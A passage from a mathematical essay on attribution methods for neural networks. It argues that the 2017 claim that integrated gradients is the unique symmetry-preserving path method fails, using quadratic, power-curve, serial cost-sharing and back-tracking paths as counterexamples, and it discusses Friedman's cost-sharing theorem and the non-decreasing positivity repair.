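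If the mixed derivative is 0 everywhere, the function has the form $f(x_1)+f(x_2)$, and every path between these endpoints gives the two inputs equal credit. You therefore can't use a purely additive model to tell whether a path is curved.

The formula also extends the theorem to monotone paths that pause, such as staircases. If the path leaves the diagonal, a small disc fits between the two. There is a smooth symmetric function whose mixed derivative is positive on this disc and on its mirror image across the diagonal, and zero everywhere else. Integrating that derivative over $x_1$ and then over $x_2$ produces the function. Only the first disc contributes to the difference in credit, because its mirror image lies on the side of the diagonal that the path avoids during this excursion, so the credits are unequal. If the model has more than two variables, a test function that ignores the others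 gives the same result (own calculation).

### Groups of variables that must move together

Lerma and Lucas extend the theorem from pairs to groups in a corollary. If several variables have the same baseline value and the same input value, and the path gives equal credit to every pair of them, then the path restricted to those variables is a straight line. (The printed corollary uses different index sets for its assumptions and conclusion, but the statement only makes sense if they are the same set.) The theorem makes the coordinates in each pair equal, so all of them follow a single function $s(t)$, and the points $(s(t),\dots,s(t))$ lie on a line. Like the theorem, the corollary requires the path to be monotone.

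When a greyscale image model has a black baseline and the input is uniformly grey, all the pixels are in one group, so the axiom forces a monotone path to be straight. The 2017 proof used such a pair, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones.

The condition need not cover variables with equal start and end values because, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in their proof, such variables stay fixed on a monotone path. The axiom forces a monotone path to be straight exactly when all the variables that change share one baseline value and one input value. For example, a picture of a single grey shape on a black background forces the straight line, because the background pixels stay at 0 and the shape's pixels all change from 0 to the same grey value. The fixed pixels get no credit, which Lundstrom and colleagues describe as a problem for integrated gradients when black pixels matter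 to the model, as in a picture of a blackbird.

Some models meet the condition for every input. One application in the 2017 paper is a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Sundararajan and colleagues encode each atom's type as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1, and their baseline sets all these numbers to zero. Each atom feature therefore either stays at 0 or goes from 0 to 1, so all the atom features that change belong to one group. If a model has only features of this kind and always uses the zero baseline, Theorem 1 is true for monotone paths.

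The path need not be straight once the image has two brightness levels. Suppose the baseline is black and the image contains some pixels of brightness 100 and others of brightness 200. The axiom requires all the dim pixels to follow one function, $100\,s(t)$, and all the bright pixels to follow another, $200\,r(t)$, where $s$ and $r$ both rise from 0 to 1. It imposes no relation between $s$ and $r$. The straight line has $s=r$, but $s(t)=t$ and $r(t)=t^2$ also satisfy the axiom.

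This freedom can change the explanation considerably. With one pixel of each kind, the symmetric function $F=x_1x_2/20{,}000$ rises from 0 to 1. The straight line gives each pixel $\tfrac12$ credit, while the other timetables give $\tfrac13$ to the dim pixel and $\tfrac23$ to the bright one (own calculation). Neither result violates the axiom, because the two pixels have different input values.

Pixels of equal brightness must move together along the path even if the network does not treat them symmetrically. Swapping a corner pixel with one in the centre usually changes a classifier's output, so the axiom rarely requires equal credit for the two pixels in that network. But in a path method the path does not depend on the function, so the same path must also serve every function that is symmetric in those two pixels, and the theorem therefore applies to that path.

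### How many inputs the axiom constrains

The restriction is substantial for a digital photograph. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 variables, but with the usual 256 brightness levels, its pixels can take at most 255 different values other than black. With a black baseline, a monotone path that satisfies the axiom therefore has at most 255 separate timetables instead of 50,176. A straight line has only one, so the axiom still allows many curved paths for a typical photograph (own calculation).

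The restriction depends on the baseline as much as on the image. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of pure noise signifies the absence of objects as well as a black one does. Lundstrom and colleagues list other researchers' proposals to use blurred images, random noise or training images as baselines. Most of these choices give different pixels different starting values. For example, 196 pixels of equal brightness form 19,110 pairs, and the axiom ties all of them when the baseline is black. If each baseline pixel instead takes one of the 256 levels at random, two given pixels start at the same level with probability $\tfrac{1}{256}$, so the axiom ties only about 75 of the pairs on average (own calculation).

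Text models have few ties even with a baseline of zeros. Their inputs are embeddings, lists of real numbers that the network learns for each word, and two of these numbers are equal only by coincidence. A word that occurs twice in a sentence is an exception if the network receives the plain word vectors. Each number in the first copy then equals the corresponding number in the second, and the axiom requires the two to move together along the path.

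With continuous inputs, almost no input has tied variables, even if every variable starts at zero. In that case, variables $i$ and $j$ are tied only when $x_i=x_j$, and the $n(n-1)/2$ surfaces defined by these equations have zero total volume. The axiom therefore imposes no condition for almost every input, and a method may take any path to such an input.

The axiom does not even require similar credit for variables with nearly equal values. Take $F=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$. For the input $(100,100)$, a symmetry-preserving method must credit each variable with 5,000. For the input $(100,101)$, the same method may use a staircase path that raises $x_1$ first, giving $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ all 10,100 (own calculation). Requiring attributions to vary continuously with the input would exclude this jump, but would still allow paths that bend gradually away from the straight line as the two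 input values move apart.

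## Curved paths that still give equal credit

A counterexample to the 2017 theorem has to specify a path for every pair of baseline and input. It preserves symmetry if two variables move together whenever they are equal in both the baseline and the input. If at least one of its paths is also curved, it refutes the theorem. Its paths should be monotone too, because otherwise a defender of the theorem could reply that Sundararajan and colleagues meant only monotone paths. Two such counterexamples come from papers on integrated gradients, though one needs a repair to make it monotone. A third comes from cost sharing, where economists were already using it in the 1990s.

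We can compare all three on the function $F=x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,\tfrac12)$. The output rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and integrated gradients gives each variable $\tfrac14$. The axiom does not require equal credit here because the two input values differ, even though the function is symmetric. Throughout, $d_i=x_i-x_i'$ is the change in variable $i$.

### A quadratic curve

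Lerma and Lucas published the first counterexample in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For two variables, they add a quadratic term to the straight line:

$$\gamma_i(t)=x_i'+t\,d_i+t(t-1)\,D\,\operatorname{sgn}(d_i),\qquad D=(x_1'-x_2')^2+(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(d_i)$ is 1 if the variable increases, $-1$ if it decreases and 0 if it stays the same. The factor $t(t-1)$ is zero at $t=0$ and $t=1$, so the path still starts at the baseline and ends at the input. $D$ measures how far the two variables are from matching. If they match in both the baseline and the input, then $D=0$ and the path is the straight line, which gives symmetric variables equal credit, so the method preserves symmetry.

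In the comparison example, $D=\tfrac14$ and the path is $\big(\tfrac{3t+t^2}{4},\tfrac{t+t^2}{4}\big)$. Halfway through, at $t=\tfrac12$, $x_1$ has covered about 44% of its distance and $x_2$ has covered 37.5%, so the path is curved. The credit to $x_1$ is

$$\int_0^1\frac{t+t^2}{4}\cdot\frac{3+2t}{4}\,dt=\frac{11}{48},$$

and $x_2$ gets the remaining $\tfrac{13}{48}$ (own calculation). Both coordinates increase all the time, so this one path is already enough to refute the theorem for monotone paths.

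Lerma and Lucas go further and infer that the theorem would fail even if paths had to be monotone, since they include the sign factor "to make sure that the paths are monotonic". Their conclusion is right, but the sign factor does not make every path monotone. The speed of coordinate $i$ at the start is $\operatorname{sgn}(d_i)\,(|d_i|-D)$, which points away from the input whenever $D$ is larger than $|d_i|$. The path is monotone only if $D \le |d_i|$ for every variable that changes (own calculation).

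For example, on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $D=4$ and the first coordinate is $4t^2-3t$. It is negative between $t=0$ and $t=\tfrac34$, with a minimum of $-\tfrac{9}{16}$ at $t=\tfrac38$. If the variables are pixel brightnesses, the attributions depend on the model's output at negative brightness, which no image can have.

How often the path is monotone depends on the units, because $D$ is a sum of squares. With a black baseline and two brightness values drawn at random, the path is monotone for about 70% of inputs if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but for only about 8% if it runs from 0 to 255 (own calculation).

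The repair is easy because a path method can use a different path for each pair of endpoints. It can use the quadratic curve where that curve is monotone and the straight line everywhere else. A smoother alternative is to replace $D$ with $mD/(1+D)$, where $m$ is the smaller of the non-zero changes. The new coefficient is always below $m$, so neither coordinate reverses, and it is still zero when the variables match. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the repaired path is $(0.2t+0.8t^2,\;2.2t+0.8t^2)$, which is monotone and curved. For $x_1x_2$, it gives about 1.77 to $x_1$ and 1.23 to $x_2$, while the straight line gives 1.5 to each (own calculation).

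The formula covers only two variables, but it extends to more if $D$ becomes the sum of squared differences over all pairs of variables. Variables that match then have identical formulas, so they still move together, although a larger $D$ makes the repair more necessary.

### A power curve

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample that needs no such repair. Each variable follows its own power of $t$:

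$$\gamma_i(t)=x_i'+d_i\,t^{\,d_i^2}.$$

The original definition covers two variables between 0 and 1. The power $t^{d_i^2}$ never decreases as $t$ increases, so every path is monotone. If two variables have equal baseline values and equal input values, they have the same $d_i$ and follow the same formula, so the method preserves symmetry. Each formula uses only the variable's own change, so the same definition works for any number of variables.

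A variable with a small change has a small exponent and covers most of its distance early. In the comparison example the path is $(t,\tfrac12t^{1/4})$. By $t=0.01$, $x_1$ has covered 1% of its distance and $x_2$ about 32%. For a product, the variable that lags gets more credit than it would on the straight line. Here $x_1$ gets $\int_0^1\tfrac12t^{1/4}\,dt=\tfrac25$ and $x_2$ gets the remaining $\tfrac1{10}$ (own calculation).

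The same integral gives a general rule for the product. Between $(0,0)$ and $(a,b)$, the power path divides the total $ab$ in proportion to the squares of the changes:

$$A_1=ab\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2},\qquad A_2=ab\cdot\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The shares are equal when $a=b$, as the axiom requires, and unequal for any other positive $a$ and $b$ (own calculation). Integrated gradients gives each variable half in every case.

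Two details in the published description need correcting, but neither affects the conclusion. First, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that the path differs from the straight line whenever $d_1\neq d_2$. From $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, however, the changes are 1 and $-1$, which have equal squares, so the path is the straight line $(t,1-t)$. The path is also straight if only one variable changes. Second, an exponent below 1 makes the starting speed infinite, while a piecewise smooth path normally has finite speeds. Reparametrizing the same curve fixes this. In the comparison example, setting $t=s^4$ gives $(s^4,\tfrac12s)$, which is smooth and produces the same credits (own calculation).

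With two variables, the power path is curved unless the two changes have equal size or one of them is zero. If the baseline and input are drawn at random from a continuous range, both exceptions have probability zero. So a method can preserve symmetry whenever the axiom applies and still follow a curved path for almost every pair of endpoints.

### The serial path from cost sharing

The third counterexample comes from a rule for dividing costs. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, study $n$ agents who share a technology with decreasing returns, so each further unit costs more than the last. The agent with the lowest demand, $q_1$, pays $1/n$ of the cost of producing $nq_1$ units, which is what it would owe if every agent demanded $q_1$. The agent with the next lowest demand, $q_2$, pays the same amount plus $1/(n-1)$ of the extra cost of going from $nq_1$ to $q_1+(n-1)q_2$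 units. The rule continues likewise up to the largest demand.

Suppose three agents demand 1, 2 and 4 units, and $Q$ units cost $Q^2$. If each agent demanded only 1 unit, the total cost would be 9, so the first agent pays 3 under the serial rule. Raising output from 3 to 5 units costs another 16, and the second agent pays half of that, for a total of 11. The third agent alone pays the 24 for the last two units, for a total of 35. The bills add up to 49, the cost of 7 units. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, everyone pays the average cost of 7 per unit, so the bills are 7, 14 and 28. If the third agent's demand rises to 10 units, the average cost rises to 13, and so does the first agent's bill. Under the serial rule, the first agent still pays 3 (own calculation).

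This rule is a path method. All demands grow from zero at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its final value. With demands of 1, 2 and 4, the path runs in straight segments through

$$(0,0,0)\to(1,1,1)\to(1,2,2)\to(1,2,4).$$

All three agents share the extra cost equally on the first segment, only two do on the second, and one agent pays all of it on the third. Integrating each agent's marginal cost along these segments gives the bills of 3, 11 and 35.

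The original rule covers a single good. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1999, study serial cost sharing for several different goods, alongside Aumann-Shapley pricing. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, explicitly describes their serial rule as a path method that measures marginal cost along a curve "just like the Aumann-Shapley pricing mechanism". He lists the corners of the curve and gives each agent's bill as the integral of its marginal cost along it. His own subject is a related rule whose path also depends on the cost function. So a description of the serial rule as a path method was in print nineteen years before the 2017 theorem. The 2017 paper cites a work by Friedman that discusses the paths that generate the Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial methods.

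Cost sharing starts at zero, and demands only increase. For attribution, the same idea works from any baseline and in either direction:

$$\gamma_i(s)=x_i'+\operatorname{sgn}(d_i)\,\min\big(s,\,|d_i|\big),$$

where $s$ runs from 0 to the largest change. No coordinate ever reverses. Variables that match in the baseline and the input move together and stop together, so the method preserves symmetry. The path is curved, or more exactly bent, whenever two variables change by different non-zero amounts.

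For an image with a black baseline, the straight line passes through faded copies of the image, in which every pixel has the same fraction of its final brightness. The serial path instead passes through copies with a cap on brightness. At stage $s$, pixels darker than $s$ have their final value and all others have brightness $s$.

In the comparison example, the serial path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and then to $(1,\tfrac12)$. Each variable gets $\tfrac18$ on the first segment. Only $x_1$ changes on the second, and it gets another $\tfrac14$. The total credits are therefore $\tfrac38$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac18$ for $x_2$ (own calculation). The table compares them with the credits from the other paths.

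| Path | Curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $(t,\tfrac12t)$ | $\tfrac14=0.25$ | $\tfrac14=0.25$ | Always |
| Quadratic | $\big(\tfrac{3t+t^2}{4},\tfrac{t+t^2}{4}\big)$ | $\tfrac{11}{48}\approx0.229$ | $\tfrac{13}{48}\approx0.271$ | Here, but not for all endpoints |
| Power | $(t,\tfrac12t^{1/4})$ | $\tfrac25=0.4$ | $\tfrac1{10}=0.1$ | Always |
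| Serial | $(0,0)\to(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\to(1,\tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac38=0.375$ | $\tfrac18=0.125$ | Always |

The credits in each row add up to $\tfrac12$, as completeness requires. If the input is $(1,1)$ instead, all four methods follow the straight line and give $\tfrac12$ to each variable.

Which path gives an input more credit depends on the model. In the logistic model $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$ with the same endpoints, the output rises by about 0.318. The straight line gives $x_1$ about 0.212 of this, and the serial path gives it about 0.202 (own calculation). The serial path gives $x_1$ less because $x_1$ makes the second half of its move after $x_2$ has stopped, where the logistic curve is flatter.

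Attributions from the power and serial paths vary continuously with the input, unlike those from the method that switches to a staircase at $(100,101)$. The serial path to $(100,101)$ follows the diagonal to $(100,100)$ and then raises $x_2$ by 1. For $x_1x_2$ it gives 5,000 to $x_1$ and 5,100 to $x_2$, close to the 5,050 that the straight line gives each (own calculation). Requiring continuity would therefore not exclude the serial path.

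### A stronger symmetry axiom

All these paths rely on the axiom not constraining cases where two variables have different values. An obvious response is to extend the axiom to those cases by requiring that, if the model treats the two variables alike, swapping their values should swap their credits. The credits for $(1,3)$ should then be the credits for $(3,1)$ in reverse order. The extended axiom can't require equal credit, because every path method would fail that test on $x_1+x_2$.

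Lundstrom and Razaviyayn formulate this as *strong symmetry-preserving*. Let $x^*$ be the point $x$ with the values of variables $i$ and $j$ swapped. For every function $F$ that is symmetric in these variables, the axiom requires

$$A_i(x,x',F)=A_j(x^*,x'^*,F).$$

If the two variables equal each other in the baseline and also in the input, swapping them changes nothing, and the condition becomes the original axiom. So every method that satisfies the strong version also satisfies the original.

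The strong version excludes methods that treat variables differently merely because of their order in the list. For example, one method follows the straight line when the two variables match, and otherwise raises $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second. It satisfies the original axiom. But for $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, it gives $x_1$ no credit at the input $(100,101)$ and gives $x_2$ all 10,100 at the input $(101,100)$, while the strong axiom requires these two credits to be equal (own calculation).

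The strong axiom still does not single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show this with a method on the square from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$ that follows the straight line for all but two pairs of endpoints. From the baseline $(1,0)$ to the input $(2,1)$ it turns a corner, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ it follows the mirror image of that path:

$$(1,0)\to(2,0)\to(2,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0,1)\to(0,2)\to(1,2).$$

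On the first path, only $x_1$ moves on the first leg, so its credit is $F(2,0)-F(1,0)$. On the mirror path, $x_2$ moves first and gets $F(0,2)-F(0,1)$, which is the same amount because $F$ is symmetric. The credits for the second legs match for the same reason. For $F=x_1x_2$, the corner path gives $(0,2)$ and its mirror image gives $(2,0)$, while the straight lines give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac32)$ and $(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$ (own calculation). Both methods therefore satisfy the strong axiom but assign different credits.

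A method that changes course for just two pairs of endpoints may look like an exploited loophole. A stricter axiom that required attributions to vary smoothly with the endpoints would close that particular one. It would not help much, because the power and serial paths satisfy the strong axiom as well. For two variables, write $\gamma$ for the path from $x'$ to $x$, and $\gamma^*$ for the same path with its coordinates swapped. Suppose a method always uses $\gamma^*$ for the swapped endpoints. Since $F$ is symmetric, its partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ at a swapped point equals its partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ at the original point. Therefore

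$$A_2(x^*,x'^*,F)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}\big(\gamma^*(t)\big)\,(\gamma^*)_2'(t)\,dt=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_1'(t)\,dt=A_1(x,x',F),$$

which is the strong axiom (own calculation). With more variables, the same argument works for any two of them.

The power path meets the condition because the same formula gives every variable's coordinate and depends only on that variable's baseline and input values. Swapping the values of two variables therefore swaps their coordinates along the whole path. The same holds for the serial path. If the input in the comparison example is $(\tfrac12,1)$ instead of $(1,\tfrac12)$, the power path gives $(\tfrac1{10},\tfrac25)$ and the serial path gives $(\tfrac18,\tfrac38)$, which are the table's entries in reverse order. The quadratic path also meets the condition, with or without the repair, because $D$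 does not change when the variables are swapped. Lerma and Lucas had already noted in 2021 that their choice of path is symmetric in this sense, but they did not make it an axiom.

The calculation also shows why this kind of strengthening fails. The strong axiom relates the path for one pair of endpoints to the path for the mirrored pair. For example, a method can choose any path for $(0,0)\to(1,3)$ and use its mirror image for $(0,0)\to(3,1)$. The axiom restricts the shape of a path only when the pair of endpoints is its own mirror image, and the original axiom already covered those cases.

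### Are such paths artificial?

Lerma and Lucas admit that their curve is "an artificial modification of a straight-line". They recommend keeping the straight line unless an alternative is justified, because it is the simplest path with the desired properties. This is reasonable practical advice. Nobody has offered a reason to explain an image classifier with the quadratic curve, and the exponent $d_i^2$ in the power path serves only to refute the theorem.

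Theorem 1 is a claim about every path method, so even a contrived counterexample refutes it. To exclude contrived paths, the theorem would have to state a condition that they violate.

The serial path also comes from research on cost sharing, so it is hard to dismiss as an artificial example designed to refute a claim about neural networks. Moulin and Shenker recommend the serial rule because of how people behave under it. When agents choose their own demands and their preferences meet standard assumptions, the rule leads to a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its demand alone. Groups cannot gain by changing their demands together either. No other smooth cost-sharing mechanism has a unique equilibrium for all such preferences.

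For the version with several goods, Friedman and Moulin consider methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy the dummy axiom. Among these, they single out serial cost sharing by demand monotonicity (an agent who asks for more never pays less) and a cap on cost shares when the goods are homogeneous. They single out the Aumann-Shapley rule by scale invariance and average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods. Sprumont (2010) later gave another set of axioms for the serial rule in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*. The main axiom is that if every member of a group asks for more, their bills cannot all go down.

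The straight line violates demand monotonicity even for simple symmetric functions. Two resistors of $x_1$ and $x_2$ ohms wired in parallel have combined resistance $F=x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$. Keep $x_2=1$ and use the baseline $(0,0)$. If $x_1=1$, the total is $\tfrac12$ and each resistor gets $\tfrac14$. If $x_1$ increases to 3, the total rises to $\tfrac34$, but the straight line gives $x_1$ only $\tfrac3{16}$. The serial path gives it $\tfrac12$ (own calculation). In cost sharing, a rule like the straight line's would let an agent cut its bill by asking for more. This incentive doesn't arise when explaining a model, so demand monotonicity matters less there, but it is still a recognised reason for preferring a curved path.

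The serial path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ first runs along the diagonal, where $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no partial derivatives, so the path's attributions for that function are undefined. The straight line between the same points avoids this problem because it leaves the diagonal immediately.

The straight line is only slightly simpler than the serial path. When the baseline is zero, integrated gradients evaluates the gradient at points $tx$. For positive inputs, the serial path method evaluates it at the input with every value capped at $s$, and credits only the variables that have not yet reached their input values. Both methods need one gradient evaluation per point.

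Simplicity can justify the straight line as a default, but it doesn't show that the attributions from other paths are wrong. The uniqueness claim was supposed to show this, because it said every other path breaks a rule that any reasonable method should obey. But the serial path obeys the symmetry rule, even in its strong form. It does break scale invariance, as Koster pointed out in 1998, because changing the units of one demand can change the bills.

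## Functions and paths that the cost-sharing results did not cover

The serial path and the other counterexamples refute Theorem 1, the second step of the 2017 argument for integrated gradients. The first step, Proposition 2, also fails. It states that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues took it from a theorem about cost sharing and gave no separate proof for neural networks, which are less regular than cost functions. Because a network's variables can have negative credit, the four axioms no longer exclude paths that double back. Networks can also have kinks, where integrated gradients is sometimes undefined.

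### What Friedman proved

The theorem comes from Friedman's 2004 paper on paths in cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues list its conditions in their 2022 critique:

- The cost function has continuous derivatives.
- The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, and it never falls as a demand rises.
- The baseline is always zero.
- No agent's share is negative.

Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is a *mixture* of monotone path methods. For each input, a mixture averages each variable's credit over a probability distribution on the monotone paths from the baseline to that input. The distribution may depend on the input but not on the cost function. The Shapley value is the mixture that gives all $n!$ staircases equal probability, and integrated gradients is the one that gives the straight line probability 1. In an earlier working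 paper, Friedman described such mixtures as possibly infinite.

The theorem is therefore not about single paths. If "path methods" in Proposition 2 means methods with one path per pair of endpoints, the Shapley value is a counterexample, because it satisfies all four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues read the proposition more generously, as a claim about mixtures of monotone paths, and show that it is still false.

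Sundararajan and colleagues justify the proposition by saying that cost sharing corresponds to attribution with a baseline of zero. But a network doesn't have to meet any of the four conditions. For example, a classifier's score for "dog" can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and that pixel may then deserve negative credit.

Some of these differences are harmless. Moving the zero point of each variable turns any baseline into a zero baseline, and subtracting the constant $F(x')$ doesn't change any credits. Adding a steep enough linear function to a smooth function that falls in places makes it nondecreasing. The important condition is the last one, because without it the theorem no longer excludes paths that double back.

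### A counterexample with negative credit

Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $F=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. Their path goes around three sides of the unit square:

$$(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1)\to(1,0).$$

On the first leg $x_1=0$, so raising $x_2$ has no effect. On the second leg $x_2=1$, and raising $x_1$ gives it a credit of 1. On the third leg $x_1=1$, and lowering $x_2$ back to 0 gives it a credit of $-1$. The attribution is $(1,-1)$, and its entries sum to the total change of 0.

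Like every path method, this one satisfies all four axioms. But $F$ never decreases on the square, so monotone paths that only raise variables cannot give either variable negative credit, and averaging their credits cannot produce a negative value. The method is therefore not a mixture of monotone path methods, and Proposition 2 is false.

Two later uniqueness claims have the same fault. One is in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), which repeats the proposition and adds an axiom that attributions must not depend on units. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this version with a path that goes once around the square before following the straight line.

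The other claim, from *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, is that any linear method that ignores units can be written as the difference between two cost-sharing solutions. Lundstrom and colleagues refute it with a one-variable method that always reverses the sign of the change, giving a credit of $F(x')-F(x)$. This method is linear and ignores units, but when the cost rises from 0 to 1, the credit is $-1$, which is not a permissible cost share.

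### An axiom that restores the theorem

To repair these claims, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. It says that no variable may get negative credit if moving any variable from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, whatever values the other variables take between their own baseline and input values. This applies the cost-sharing rule against negative shares to attribution, but only where the function behaves like a cost. The three-sided path breaks the axiom by giving $x_2$ a credit of $-1$.

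With this axiom, the theorem holds for all functions with continuous derivatives and for any baseline. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a mixture of monotone path methods. The proof reduces attribution to cost sharing in four steps:

1. Only the function's values in the box between baseline and input matter. If two functions agree there, their difference is 0 throughout the box, so neither the difference nor its negative ever falls. By the new axiom, both have non-negative credits, which must therefore be zero.
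2. Shifting each variable, and reversing its direction if necessary, moves the baseline to zero and makes every input value non-negative.
3. The function's slopes are bounded on the box, so adding a linear function $c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n$ with large enough coefficients gives a function that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum.
4. The axioms fix the credit for the linear function. By dummy, only $x_i$ can get credit for $c_ix_i$, and by completeness it gets the whole change. Linearity then allows us to subtract these credits.

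For example, $F=-x_1x_2$ decreases on the unit square, but $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ does not. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each variable a credit of $\tfrac12$ for the second function. Subtracting the credit of 1 that each variable gets for $x_1+x_2$ leaves $-\tfrac12$ each, which is the correct attribution for $F$ (own calculation).

The repaired theorem narrows the choice to mixtures of monotone paths, which still include the Shapley value, the serial path and every staircase.

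### A conjecture about all paths

The counterexample to Proposition 2 is a path method, although not a monotone one. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore conjecture that the original four axioms characterise mixtures of *all* paths, provided the paths in each mixture have bounded length.

They include the bound because a path can go around the unit square any number of times before following the straight line to $(1,1)$. For $x_1x_2$, each clockwise lap adds 1 to the credit of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from the credit of $x_2$. Suppose a mixture makes $2^k$ clockwise laps with probability $\tfrac1{2^k}$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$ Each value of $k$ adds about 1 to the average credit of $x_1$, so that average is infinite.

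The conjecture was left open, but it fails for networks that have only smooth layers (own calculation). For two variables, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, a counterexample starts with the integrated gradients credits and moves an amount equal to the mixed derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ at the centre of the square from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The credits still add up to the change in output, and the method is still linear. If $F$ does not depend on one of the variables, the mixed derivative is zero, so that variable still gets no credit. The method also depends only on the function, so it satisfies all four axioms.

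But no mixture of paths of bounded length gives the same credits as the altered method. If every path has length at most $L$, the credit to $x_1$ is at most $L$ times the steepest slope of $F$ in $x_1$. For the function $x_1\,\sigma\big(k(x_2-\tfrac12)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, that slope is below 1 for every $k$, so a mixture gives $x_1$ at most $L$. The mixed derivative at the centre is $k/4$, so the altered method gives $x_1$ more than $L$ once $k$ exceeds $4L$.

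The four axioms allow this because they do not limit how much credit can change when the function changes slightly. Non-decreasing positivity excludes the altered method because, when $k$ is large, the method gives $x_2$ negative credit even though this function never decreases. The example does not settle the conjecture for networks with kinks, where the mixed derivative may not exist.

### A symmetric path that doubles back

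The path that circles the square once does not threaten Theorem 1, because it breaks the symmetry axiom. If it runs anticlockwise, it gives $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac32)$ for $x_1x_2$. One might hope that equal credit excludes all paths that double back, but it does not (own calculation). Consider the path

$$(0,0)\to(1,0)\to(1,1)\to(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1).$$

The path goes up one staircase, returns along the diagonal and goes up the opposite staircase. The table gives the credits on each leg, first for any smooth function $F$ and then for $x_1^2x_2$.

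| Leg | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Credits for $x_1^2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)\to(1,0)$ | $F(1,0)-F(0,0)$ | 0 | $(0,0)$ |
| $(1,0)\to(1,1)$ | 0 | $F(1,1)-F(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(1,1)\to(0,0)$ | $-\mathrm{IG}_1$ | $-\mathrm{IG}_2$ | $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ |
| $(0,0)\to(0,1)$ | 0 | $F(0,1)-F(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $(0,1)\to(1,1)$ | $F(1,1)-F(0,1)$ | 0 | $(1,0)$ |

The two staircases together give each variable twice its Shapley value $\phi_i$, and the return leg takes away its integrated gradient. The total is

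$$A_i=2\phi_i-\mathrm{IG}_i .$$

The Shapley value and integrated gradients both give symmetric variables equal credit when their values match, so this path does too. But it is not the straight line. For $x_1^2x_2$ it gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, while integrated gradients, which uses the straight line, gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$.

The earlier counterexamples needed endpoints where the two variables had different values. This one works between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the only kind of endpoints used in the 2017 proof. Even after repair, the proof's test function does not rule out this path. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the function is $x_1x_2$, and the path gives each variable $\tfrac12$. The theorem in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* still holds because it assumes a monotone path, and this example shows that the assumption is necessary.

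More rounds move the credits further from those of the straight line. If the path makes $m$ rounds of both staircases, returning along the diagonal before each new climb, input $i$ gets $2m\,\phi_i-(2m-1)\,\mathrm{IG}_i$. For $x_1^2x_2$, $x_1$ gets $(2-m)/3$, which is $\tfrac13$ for one round, 0 for two and $-\tfrac13$ for three.

With $n$ variables, a path also preserves symmetry if it climbs all $n!$ staircases in turn, returning along the straight line between climbs. Such a path is as useless in practice as the quadratic and power curves.

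Stretching this path to fit the box between any baseline and input gives a complete method. If the baseline and input differ in only one variable, the stretched path moves back and forth along a line, and that variable gets the whole change. The method therefore satisfies sensitivity(a), unlike the three-sided path. Stretching also makes the attributions independent of units, so an axiom about units would not exclude the method.

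Non-decreasing positivity does exclude it. Take $F=x_2+x_1x_2(1-x_2)$ on the unit square. Its slopes, $x_2(1-x_2)$ in $x_1$ and $1+x_1(1-2x_2)$ in $x_2$, are never negative, so raising either input never lowers the output, and the axiom requires that neither input get negative credit. On the two staircases, $x_1$ moves only while $x_2$ is 0 or 1, where $x_1$ has no effect, so its Shapley value is 0. On the return leg, $x_1$ falls while $x_2$ is between 0 and 1, where $x_1$ does have an effect. Its credit there, and in total, is $-\int_0^1t(1-t)\,dt=-\tfrac16$, and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac76$.

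### Did the 2017 paper mean monotone paths?

The formal definition in the 2017 paper allows paths that double back, but a few lines earlier Sundararajan and colleagues introduce paths that "monotonically interpolate between the two points". They also state that every path method satisfies sensitivity(a), but some paths that double back do not. It is therefore fairer to read the definition as covering only monotonic paths, as Lundstrom and colleagues do.

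The argument fails whether or not path methods have to be monotone. If they do, Proposition 2 is false, because methods with non-monotone paths satisfy the same four axioms. If paths may double back, Friedman's theorem does not support Proposition 2, and Theorem 1 fails even when all the variables have equal values.

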